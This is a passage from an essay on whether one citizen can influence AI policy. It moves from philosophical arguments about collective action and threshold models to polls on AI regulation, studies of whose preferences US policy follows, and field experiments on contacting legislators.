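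Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that a wider gap usually makes the effect of crossing a threshold larger. Knowing where the thresholds are and how many other people will act does reduce the expected effect. Budolfson stipulates both facts in Richard's case, but no shopper knows them about the world's chicken trade, and Hedden doubts that industry experts do. He also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. A small drop in profits may leave this year's herd unchanged but still discourage someone from going into ranching next year.

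Hedden's argument is stronger where people really are ignorant, though he accepts that the answer always depends on the evidence and that voters are better informed than shoppers, since polls show them roughly how close the race is. One of his footnotes gives the exception that matters most for politics. If whoever runs a system sets the threshold so that contributions are unlikely to reach it, a contributor who knows this should expect little effect, even without knowing the threshold or the number of contributions. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in the chicken trade, where no producer controls the whole market. It is much more plausible for a single company that has already decided to release a model and is inviting comments for appearances.

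So the expected effect of one contribution is close to the average effect only if three conditions hold. The people who decide must receive the contribution and give it some weight. The range of likely totals must overlap the range of totals that might be enough to change the decision. And if thresholds are far apart, crossing one must have a proportionally larger effect. Whether these conditions hold depends on the institution, and field experiments on contacting legislators have tested some of them. An individual can investigate them too, for instance by asking a legislator's office how it records calls and whether the legislator has already promised to vote one way.

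### Contributions too small to notice

Some pressure has no obvious threshold. A minister who has received 300 worried letters wouldn't notice one more. Kagan discusses a harsher example, also adapted from Parfit, in which 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to feel the change, but together they cause agony.

Kagan argues that this description contradicts itself. If we asked the victim after each switch whether it hurts, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end. The answer must therefore change after some switch, and that switch made a difference the victim could perceive. Many people find this argument too quick, because it resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Hedden avoids the paradox by comparing amounts of pain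 instead. If every state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. It isn't, so at least one switch must change how much pain there is, even if the victim can't tell which.

If Hedden is right, when letters together worry a minister, at least one of them must have had some effect. His argument doesn't show how large any one letter's effect is, or whether a slightly more worried minister will act.

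Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, denies that a contribution has to make a difference to help. Many Americans who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton that year saw their votes as making some progress towards her election. Few of them, Nefsky suggests, expected one ballot to decide the result, and she thinks they were right to see their votes as useful anyway. She doesn't count every contribution as help. In her later paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, the test is roughly whether the goal might still fail because too few people act. Signing a petition therefore helps while it could still fall short, but not once it has succeeded.

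Nefsky argues that the resulting duty is imperfect in Immanuel Kant's sense. It requires a person to do enough over time but lets them choose the occasions, so they can miss a public meeting without failing in the duty, though they would fail in it if they never did anything.

James Fanciullo objects in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives the wrong answers in some cases, and that this casts doubt on whether people ever have a reason to help without making a difference. The account is also hard to use in practice. Knowing that a letter, a meeting and a donation would all help doesn't tell a person with one free evening which would do the most good, whereas expected effects can be compared, at least roughly. Nefsky may have identified a good reason to take part, but it isn't evidence of counterfactual influence, since by her own description the outcome could be the same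 without the contribution.

### Why people leave the work to others

An effective contribution may still not be worthwhile for the person who makes it. The vote worth about £500 to the town is worth only about 5 pence to the voter, whose own stake is £100. The economist Mancur Olson based *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) on this problem. When nobody can exclude people from a benefit, such as clean air or a safety law, each person gets it whether or not they helped to bring it about. Each is therefore tempted to "free ride" by leaving others to contribute, and the benefit may never be produced even though everyone wants it.

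Olson used this to explain why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups with a little. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would be worth £10 to each of a million people and would cost each of ten companies £1 million. The total gain and the total loss are both £10 million. A company might spend £100,000 on lobbyists for a fair chance of avoiding the rule. A citizen who gives up two evenings to support it has probably lost time worth more than £10, and would be worse off even if the effort were certain to succeed. Companies and their trade groups do most of the AI lobbying in Washington, as Olson's theory would predict, although companies also have more money.

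Free riding is common but not inevitable. Olson's main remedy was selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. For example, a professional association may lobby for a whole occupation but offer insurance and a journal only to its members. Small groups have an advantage because their members notice who is absent, and a large movement can gain some of this advantage by dividing into local branches. Sometimes one person or company has so much at stake that it pays for everything, even though others benefit without contributing.

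People who care about others can also escape the problem, because they count the £500 and not just the 5 pence. Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan have argued that voting can be rational for such people when the stakes are high and the race is close. But people don't always act on good intentions. Someone who keeps meaning to write to a legislator about AI may do better to join a local group with regular meetings and agreed tasks.

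### How one person can start or stop a crowd

In practice, people watch one another when deciding whether to act, which the discussion so far has left out. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out some of the consequences in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting, the person with threshold 1 joins, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join, and the protest would end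 with one person.

The two crowds have almost identical opinions, with one person in the second slightly more hesitant. Yet a journalist who saw only the results might report that the first town was furious and the second indifferent. One visitor who will protest regardless of what others do is enough to get the second crowd protesting too. The visitor brings the number of protesters to two, which is enough for both people with threshold 2. Four protesters are then enough for the next two people, and soon everyone in the square has joined in.

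The example also shows why individual effects needn't add up to the group's total. In the first crowd, removing the person with threshold 50 stops the protest at 50 people, so that person's presence adds 50 protesters. Removing the person with threshold 1 stops it at one person, a difference of 99. Adding up these effects for all 100 people gives 5,050 protesters, although the full protest has only 100.

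Sudden jumps can also occur in crowds without an artificially perfect chain of thresholds. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is just under about 12.2, only around six people end up acting. When it is slightly larger, nearly everybody does, because there are just enough people with low thresholds to draw in the rest. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the average could not predict which outcome would occur.

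For a person with no special position, acting early and visibly may therefore matter more than being one of many. An employee who openly raises a concern about an AI tool may find that several colleagues were waiting for someone else to go first. But most chains of people who would each follow the last have gaps, so most people who act first aren't followed by a crowd. In the model, one person has a small chance of a large effect, as in Kagan's argument, and there is no reason to expect the crowd to want what its first member wanted.

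### When effort backfires

A small chance of doing great harm counts the same way as a small chance of doing great good, and Kagan's examples are mostly about harm. The expected effect of an action is the chance that it helps times the size of the benefit, minus the chance that it does harm times the size of the harm. If the result is negative, acting more often makes things worse.

A person can do harm by supporting the wrong side. Hedden notes that voters should discount the value of a vote by how unsure they are which candidate is better. Suppose that a voter in the town is 75% confident, and that the wrong result would do as much harm as the right one would do good. The value of the vote falls from £500 to £500 × (0.75 − 0.25), or £250. At 50% confidence the vote is worth nothing, and below that it does harm on average. This uncertainty is no reason to think that individuals lack influence,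 since a dictator who could settle the question alone would face it too.

An action can also backfire. Suppose a protest outside an AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading it to delay a risky release, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a backlash that does three times as much damage as the delay would do good. If the delay is worth 1,000 units, the expected benefit is 1 unit and the expected damage is 1.5. The protest is a bad idea even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. A different method could make the expected benefit larger than the expected damage. For instance, if a quieter protest has the same chance of success but half the risk of a backlash, the expected damage falls to 0.75 units.

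Distant effects are harder to include. Delaying one company might give its staff time to find a dangerous fault, or it might let a less careful rival take the lead. Hedden relies on long-run effects in his reply to Budolfson. He acknowledges that this raises a known problem for anyone who judges actions by their results, because people can foresee very little of what their actions will eventually cause. If someone has no idea whether an action will do more good than harm, a high chance of having some effect is no reason to take it.

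The danger grows when many people can each take the same step alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers each discover a way to remove a model's safeguards, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted but didn't. A letter to a legislator carries much less of this risk than publishing a method, because the legislator can ignore bad advice but nobody can recall a method once it is published.

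## What the public wants, and whether policy follows

Legislators may find it harder to ignore most of the electorate than a single letter. In the United States and Britain, large majorities want more caution over AI than their governments have required. Political scientists disagree about how much such majorities affect policy, and the record on AI so far is mixed.

### American opinion

In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. These figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll reported in October, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Hardly anyone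 in the second poll was unsure, which may explain why more people chose "about right" and "too slow".

Most Americans favor caution on AI even when a survey question mentions the drawbacks. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats chose the rules. The word "maintain" probably raised support, because it suggests that the rules already exist, but other wordings give similar results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead.

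Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most of the 2,051 adults polled in September 2026 thought the country must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted to slow development without stopping it. A person can hold both views if they think the American lead is secure. These answers don't make clear which the public would prefer if the government had to choose.

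Americans agree less about who should write the rules. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% of 1,001 registered voters would leave oversight to the industry, 26% to the states, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. Someone who wants strict rules could therefore favour either state laws or a single federal law replacing them.

### Britain and other countries

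The best British survey comes from the research institute NatCen, which questioned 3,513 adults in October and November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. NatCen drew them from a randomly recruited panel, which is more reliable than a panel of volunteers. The main result in its report, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, is that 72% supported laws regulating AI. But Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, describes the same 72% as the share who thought laws would make them more comfortable with AI, which a person could think without wanting any particular law.

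Parker, a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours stronger regulation, also reports a late-2025 poll of 1,928 British adults. Of these, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proven safe, even if this slows things down. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. But only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules, so respondents weren't agreeing with everything.

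People outside the United States are often less worried about AI but still want rules. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025 than in the United States, where half of adults were more concerned than excited. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 and found that 70% thought AI regulation necessary. The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer 554, published in 2025, questioned about 26,000 people in the EU about AI at work, and 84% thought it needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

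### Whether people feel represented

Many Americans feel unrepresented on AI policy. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on the issue. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Parker reports that in Britain, 84% worried that the government would put the technology industry's needs ahead of the public's. The people who felt least able to shape the rules often expected to suffer most from AI, including older people and those without higher education.

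Distrusting government isn't quite the same as believing that one has no say. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, expressed the latter view when he told AP that he didn't know where AI would end up and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This low-efficacy belief may be mistaken.

### How much the issue matters to voters

Wiblin's argument that the public could outweigh the companies holds only if AI is among voters' top three priorities. How close AI comes to that depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote when given a list of 16 issues, which put it eleventh. The economy came first with 84%. Respondents could call every issue very important, so they didn't have to choose among them.

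In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. Fewer than half a percent gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup has no category for AI, so it may have counted a few people worried about AI under unemployment. Even so, a large majority can want slower AI development while hardly anyone names AI as the country's most important problem.

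In an April 2026 poll of senior congressional staff for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. AI may have mattered more to voters by November, when more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

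A legislator's staff probably already know that most people favour AI safety rules, but they are less likely to know that a particular voter would change their vote over them. A constituent who writes to say so could therefore add information that opinion polls mostly leave out.

### The case that average citizens have no effect

In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure whose preferences American policy follows. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so their "economic elites" were more comfortable professionals than billionaires. They then checked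 whether the government adopted the change within four years.

They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and combined them into an index:

ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O is the number opposed, and a group with a mild preference counts as half. If no groups are opposed, ten in favour give 2.4 and one gives 0.7. Because of the logarithm, each extra ally adds less than the one before.

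Taken alone, the preferences of average citizens predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64 on a scale where zero means no relationship. When Gilens and Page also accounted for the affluent and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Among proposals with the same support from the affluent and interest groups, those popular with average citizens passed hardly more often than unpopular ones.

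All policy changes were difficult to enact, including popular ones. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. It would therefore be ordinary in Washington for several years to pass without an AI law that most people want.

### The critics and Gilens's reply

Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, and most of the criticism starts from this overlap. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. In "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed in about 90% of cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

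Omar Bashir questioned the statistical method in a 2015 review of the result. When two groups' preferences are so similar, the model's estimate of each group's influence depends on the few cases where they differ, and small measurement errors can shift most of the estimated influence to one group. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had influence and found that the model tended to underestimate it by a wide margin.

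Peter Enns made a different objection in "Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation" (2015). He pointed out that the two groups can differ in how much they support proposals but still rank them in the same order. Suppose that support for three proposals is as follows:

| Proposal | Middle-income support | Affluent support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 25% |

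A government that listened only to the affluent would still favor policy A most and policy C least, as middle-income people would want. Enns concluded that average citizens may be well represented even if politicians respond to someone else.

Gilens replied that this is democracy by coincidence. In the example, a government that adopts whatever most affluent people want will reject B, although most middle-income people support it. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had found that where the two groups' support differed by at least ten points, middle-income people's preferences had almost no relationship with what the government did. He and Page also objected to counting only the cases with opposing majorities. That method treats 51% support in one group and 49% in the other as a serious disagreement, but ignores a case with 90% support in one and 55% in the other.

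The critics have shown that average Americans often get the policies they want, and Bashir's simulations give good reason to distrust a figure as low as 0.03. But Gilens is right that getting what you want is different from causing it. Under the counterfactual test, people have influence only if policy would have been different had they wanted something else.

The study also measured people's opinions, not their efforts to influence policy. When Gilens and Page split the interest groups by type, mass-membership groups, such as unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP, had a coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.43 for business groups. So organisations of ordinary people had some effect, even in the study most often used to show that ordinary people are powerless.

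### When voters are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that business wins most easily when few voters are paying attention. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. The rules mattered a great deal to managers but interested almost nobody else. Managers generally got what they wanted by lobbying, supplying expertise that politicians lacked, and sitting on the informal committees that drafted the rules. When an issue attracts public attention, as executive pay sometimes has, politicians can win votes by opposing business and have a reason to learn the subject themselves.

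Paul Burstein reviewed the evidence in 2003 and concluded that public opinion substantially affects policy, and that the effect is greater on salient issues. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on salient issues.

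These studies are also observational, and salience may partly result from politics, since voters hear more about an issue when politicians are already fighting over it. More attention could also divide the public. Pew found that 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote, and if the issue becomes a marker of party identity, it may lose the bipartisan support it now has.

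### The Senate vote of July 2025

The best-known case of AI policy matching public opinion is a vote on whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban so that states enforcing such laws would lose federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for her proposal on 1 July.

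The result matched what most people wanted, but senators opposed the ban less strongly than the margin suggests. A senator who expected the ban to fail had little reason to go on record defending it. Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost, though only days earlier he and Blackburn had been discussing a shorter ban.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress to object, partly because the ban would have taken powers away from their states. The industry was divided too, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called a ten-year ban too blunt. Culpepper's theory would suggest an easy win for the companies that wanted the ban, since few voters were following the issue. Those companies lost, and opposition from state officials explains this at least as well as public opinion does.

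A researcher using process tracing to show that the public changed the outcome might look for a surge in calls to senators' offices before Blackburn changed her mind, or for mentions of voters' anger in her staff's notes. Without such evidence, another possible explanation is that senators feared future blame from voters who weren't yet paying attention.

### Pre-emption after the vote

After failing twice to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills, the ban's supporters tried to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Donald Trump had meanwhile bypassed Congress with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In Butler (2025), *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, the head of the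 Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued that an executive order alone cannot block state laws.

The order went against majority opinion in a poll that the campaign group Demand Progress had conducted shortly before. The poll asked how people would react if a Democrat in Congress favoured a ban on state AI rules. It would put off 61% of Democratic voters and 68% of independents, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. Officials were slow to carry out the order. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Commerce Department's list of objectionable state laws and two related agency proceedings had stalled by May 2026.

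A state can retreat from AI regulation without a federal statute, as Colorado did. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and that the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they were probably not the only reason, since the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025.

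In March, the White House asked Congress for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and local authorities would still decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would freeze such state laws for three years and require safety plans and twice-yearly independent audits for the largest developers. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

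After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A federal law of this kind would let states set stricter rules, whereas the June draft would have temporarily limited what states could require of developers.

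People who want AI regulation can reasonably disagree about whether federal law should override state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two speakers at a debate on 1 December disagreed, though both wanted more oversight of AI. Matt Schruers, representing the technology industry, warned that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that even a three-year freeze was too long: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Before the new Congress begins work in January 2027, Americans who want to influence the outcome could ask their representative whether they would support federal rules that states can exceed (a floor) or ones they cannot (a ceiling), which would be more useful to know than whether they support "AI safety".

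### Delays in Europe and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 but has since postponed part of it. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The Commission's main reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed. Europeans who want careful management of AI might accept a delay for that reason, although the Eurobarometer survey didn't include that question.

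The same amending law banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban followed an international scandal in January 2026, when users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised pictures of real women and children. Legislators postponed obligations that few voters had heard of but acted quickly on a harm that had been in the news for weeks. Culpepper's theory would predict this, although the ban was also much cheaper for most companies to obey than the postponed obligations.

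The mismatch is clearest in Britain. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. It needed no votes from other parties and faced no filibuster. Yet by December 2025, Parker writes, the government had proposed no AI bill, and technology secretary Liz Kendall had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation.

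### Why a match does not prove a cause

Set against what most people in the surveys wanted, the main decisions look like this:

| Decision | Matches majority opinion? |
|---|---|
| US Senate removes the ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Yes |
| Executive Order 14365 challenges state AI laws, December 2025 | No |
| No US federal law on frontier AI by December 2026 | No |
| EU postpones duties for high-risk systems, July 2026 | Probably not |
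| No British AI bill by September 2026 | No |

Five decisions are far too few for a statistical test, and a different selection would give a different score. Including the frontier AI laws that California and New York have passed, for example, would change it. The non-decisions also may not be final. Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy to pass, so the window for opinions measured in 2025 would run until 2029.

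American opinion hardly changed throughout, with heavy majorities for caution in every poll. Opinion alone therefore cannot explain why the Senate protected state laws in July and the president attacked them in December. Other factors must explain the difference, such as who had the power to decide, how organised the opponents were or how many voters were watching.

AI companies may also influence what the public wants. By autumn 2026 the heads of some of these companies were calling for a slowdown, and their warnings may have worried both the public and legislators. In that case, a new law might closely match public opinion because the companies had influenced both.

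### Whether the public should steer a technical subject

Some people would prefer that policy not follow these polls. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that citizens cannot know enough to direct complicated affairs and can at most judge whether those in charge are behaving reasonably. Survey research gives his view some support. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about an invented "Public Affairs Act" in the 1970s, about a third gave an opinion on it. Opinions on AI can be nearly as uninformed. In NatCen's survey, only 18% of British adults had heard of AI being used in welfare assessments, but 59% were concerned about it once interviewers raised it.

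The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if a shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Much AI policy divides the same way. Experts are better placed to design a test for whether a model can help make a weapon. But how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and how much growth to give up for safety are not technical questions, and experts have no special authority on them.

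Experts and the public also disagree less about regulation than Lippmann's argument would suggest. In a 2025 Pew study by McClain and colleagues, 56% of AI experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most people also don't want to do the technical work themselves. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48% wanted the government to run them and 37% wanted the companies to.

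Polls are a reasonable guide to whether a testing standard should exist and whether it should be mandatory, but a poor guide to its details. A voter doesn't need to know how to audit a model to tell a legislator that companies shouldn't choose their own auditors.

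## Experiments on contacting lawmakers and moving others to act

A voter who tells a legislator that AI companies shouldn't choose their own auditors has an effect only if the legislator takes notice. Researchers have run experiments to test whether legislators take notice of messages from voters, though such experiments are rare for questions about individual influence. The bills in those experiments were about subjects such as smoking, bullying and state spending, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

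### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, published the first of these experiments in 2009. Supporters of smoke-free workplaces emailed a randomly chosen group of New Hampshire legislators, while others received none from the campaign. The emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, the campaign sent each legislator an average of only three messages. This small number is less surprising given that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

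Bergan thought phone calls might work even better. In his conclusion, reposted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), he noted that personal contact does far more than email to get people to vote.

Bergan and his colleague Rick Cole tested calls in 2011, when a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a bill that would require every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. For *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), they first sorted the state's legislators by party, chamber and past votes on bullying, so that the groups they compared would be alike. A consulting firm then phoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office immediately. The targets were 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks, and a control group received none. Legislators in the groups assigned calls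 were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

The number of calls made no clear difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents, so a handful of calls may be enough. If so, early callers have much more effect than later ones. But the smallest target was 22 calls, so the experiment can't show the effect of a single call. Dividing 12 points by 22 calls gives about half a point per call, but this is an average for a campaign of that size.

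Calls can change legislators' votes without changing whether a bill passes. The Michigan bill passed both chambers by wide margins and would have passed without the calls.

Both estimates are imprecise, partly because legislatures are small. Michigan has 148 legislators. Suppose that half of them receive calls and that about 80% would vote yes in any case. Even if the calls do nothing, the two halves will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of:

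√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/74 + 1/74)) ≈ 0.066

That is 6.6 points, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is about twice as large, or 13 points here. Bergan and Cole reduced this noise by adjusting for party and voting record, but a study of a legislature this size can still detect only large effects. If studies with small estimates tend to go unpublished, the published estimates will be too high on average. The true effects could easily be half of the reported 12 and 20 points.

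### What legislators don't know, and whom they meet

Contacting legislators may work because they often don't know what their constituents want. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008. According to their abstract, which Washington Monthly reprinted, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. Nobody had threatened to campaign against them, so the information itself seems to have been enough.

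Letters reflect a district's views less accurately than a survey does, because people who write aren't typical. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state legislators of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, probably partly because conservatives contacted them more often. So a constituent whose views a legislator rarely hears may do more to correct such a misperception than one who repeats a familiar message. Legislators also tend to discount people who disagree with them, and Bergan advises citing sources when contacting a legislator on the other side.

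Access to legislators is unequal even among constituents. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. The visitors were the same kind of people in both groups, so their wealth or manner can't explain the difference. They weren't major donors, and Kalla and Broockman point out in a later summary that people who give much more presumably get access far more easily.

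In 2024 Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer published four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which paid lobbyists approached randomly chosen legislators about real bills. The lobbying had no significant effect on the legislators' positions. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that only three lobbyists took part and that they met each legislator once or twice, whereas lobbyists usually say their value lies in long relationships. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, reached a similar conclusion in an observational study, *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015). He found that campaign contributions had no significant effect on policy outcomes, while contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because constituents may call most about bills that already have a good chance of passing.

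### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kalla and Broockman measured who got a meeting, but a donor's meeting may not change a vote, and callers can change one without meeting anyone. Bergan and Cole tested requests from voters, while Camp and colleagues tested requests from professionals. A legislator learns little about the next election from a lobbyist's visit but might learn more from 22 calls from constituents.

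How much a legislator already knows also matters. Bullying received little media coverage and the parties had no settled positions on it, so a few calls could supply much of what a Michigan legislator knew about constituents' views on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are better known or more partisan. AI falls somewhere in between. Half of Americans agree with neither party on it, so many legislators may still be undecided, but companies already lobby heavily on it.

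State legislators also hear from fewer people than members of Congress do. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that a member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and may now receive about 3,000. A congressional office would hardly notice 22 more calls. Conditions for an AI bill in a state legislature are closer to those in Michigan, so someone with only one evening for this would probably do better to spend it on a state bill.

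Chance may also explain part of the disagreement, because each study covered few legislators and few bills. Two experiments found an effect on votes, and four found no effect from lobbyists. The evidence that constituents sometimes change votes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the effect's size.

### What congressional staff report

Surveys of congressional staff are much more encouraging. The best known is *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), for which the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, asked staff how much influence various kinds of contact would have on a member who had not reached a firm decision. 97% answered "some" or "a lot" for visits from constituents, and 90% did for individual letters. Individual emails and phone calls ranked slightly lower, followed by visits from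 lobbyists, with form letters and form emails far behind.

The same survey, often quoted as evidence that over 90% of offices will listen, is weaker evidence than the experiments. Congressional staff work for people who depend on voters, and few would admit to ignoring voters. "Some influence" is also an easy answer, since it could mean anything from a note in a database to a changed vote. The question was also about undecided members, and there may be few of those by the time a bill reaches a vote.

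Offices can behave differently from how their staff say they do. In the survey, staff said that constituents count for more than lobbyists, but Kalla and Broockman found that offices more readily gave constituents time with senior people if they had donated. In another field experiment, Daniel Butler, Christopher Karpowitz and Jeremy Pope had people write roughly 1,000 letters to congressional and state offices. The offices were more responsive to requests for help, for example with a government agency, than to letters about policy. Staff might sincerely believe that they value policy letters and still answer requests for help first.

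The survey's ranking of contact methods may be more reliable than its percentages. Staff have no obvious reason to overstate the influence of visits relative to form emails, and their ranking fits the general finding that contact has more influence when it takes more effort.

### Form emails and letters that nobody wrote

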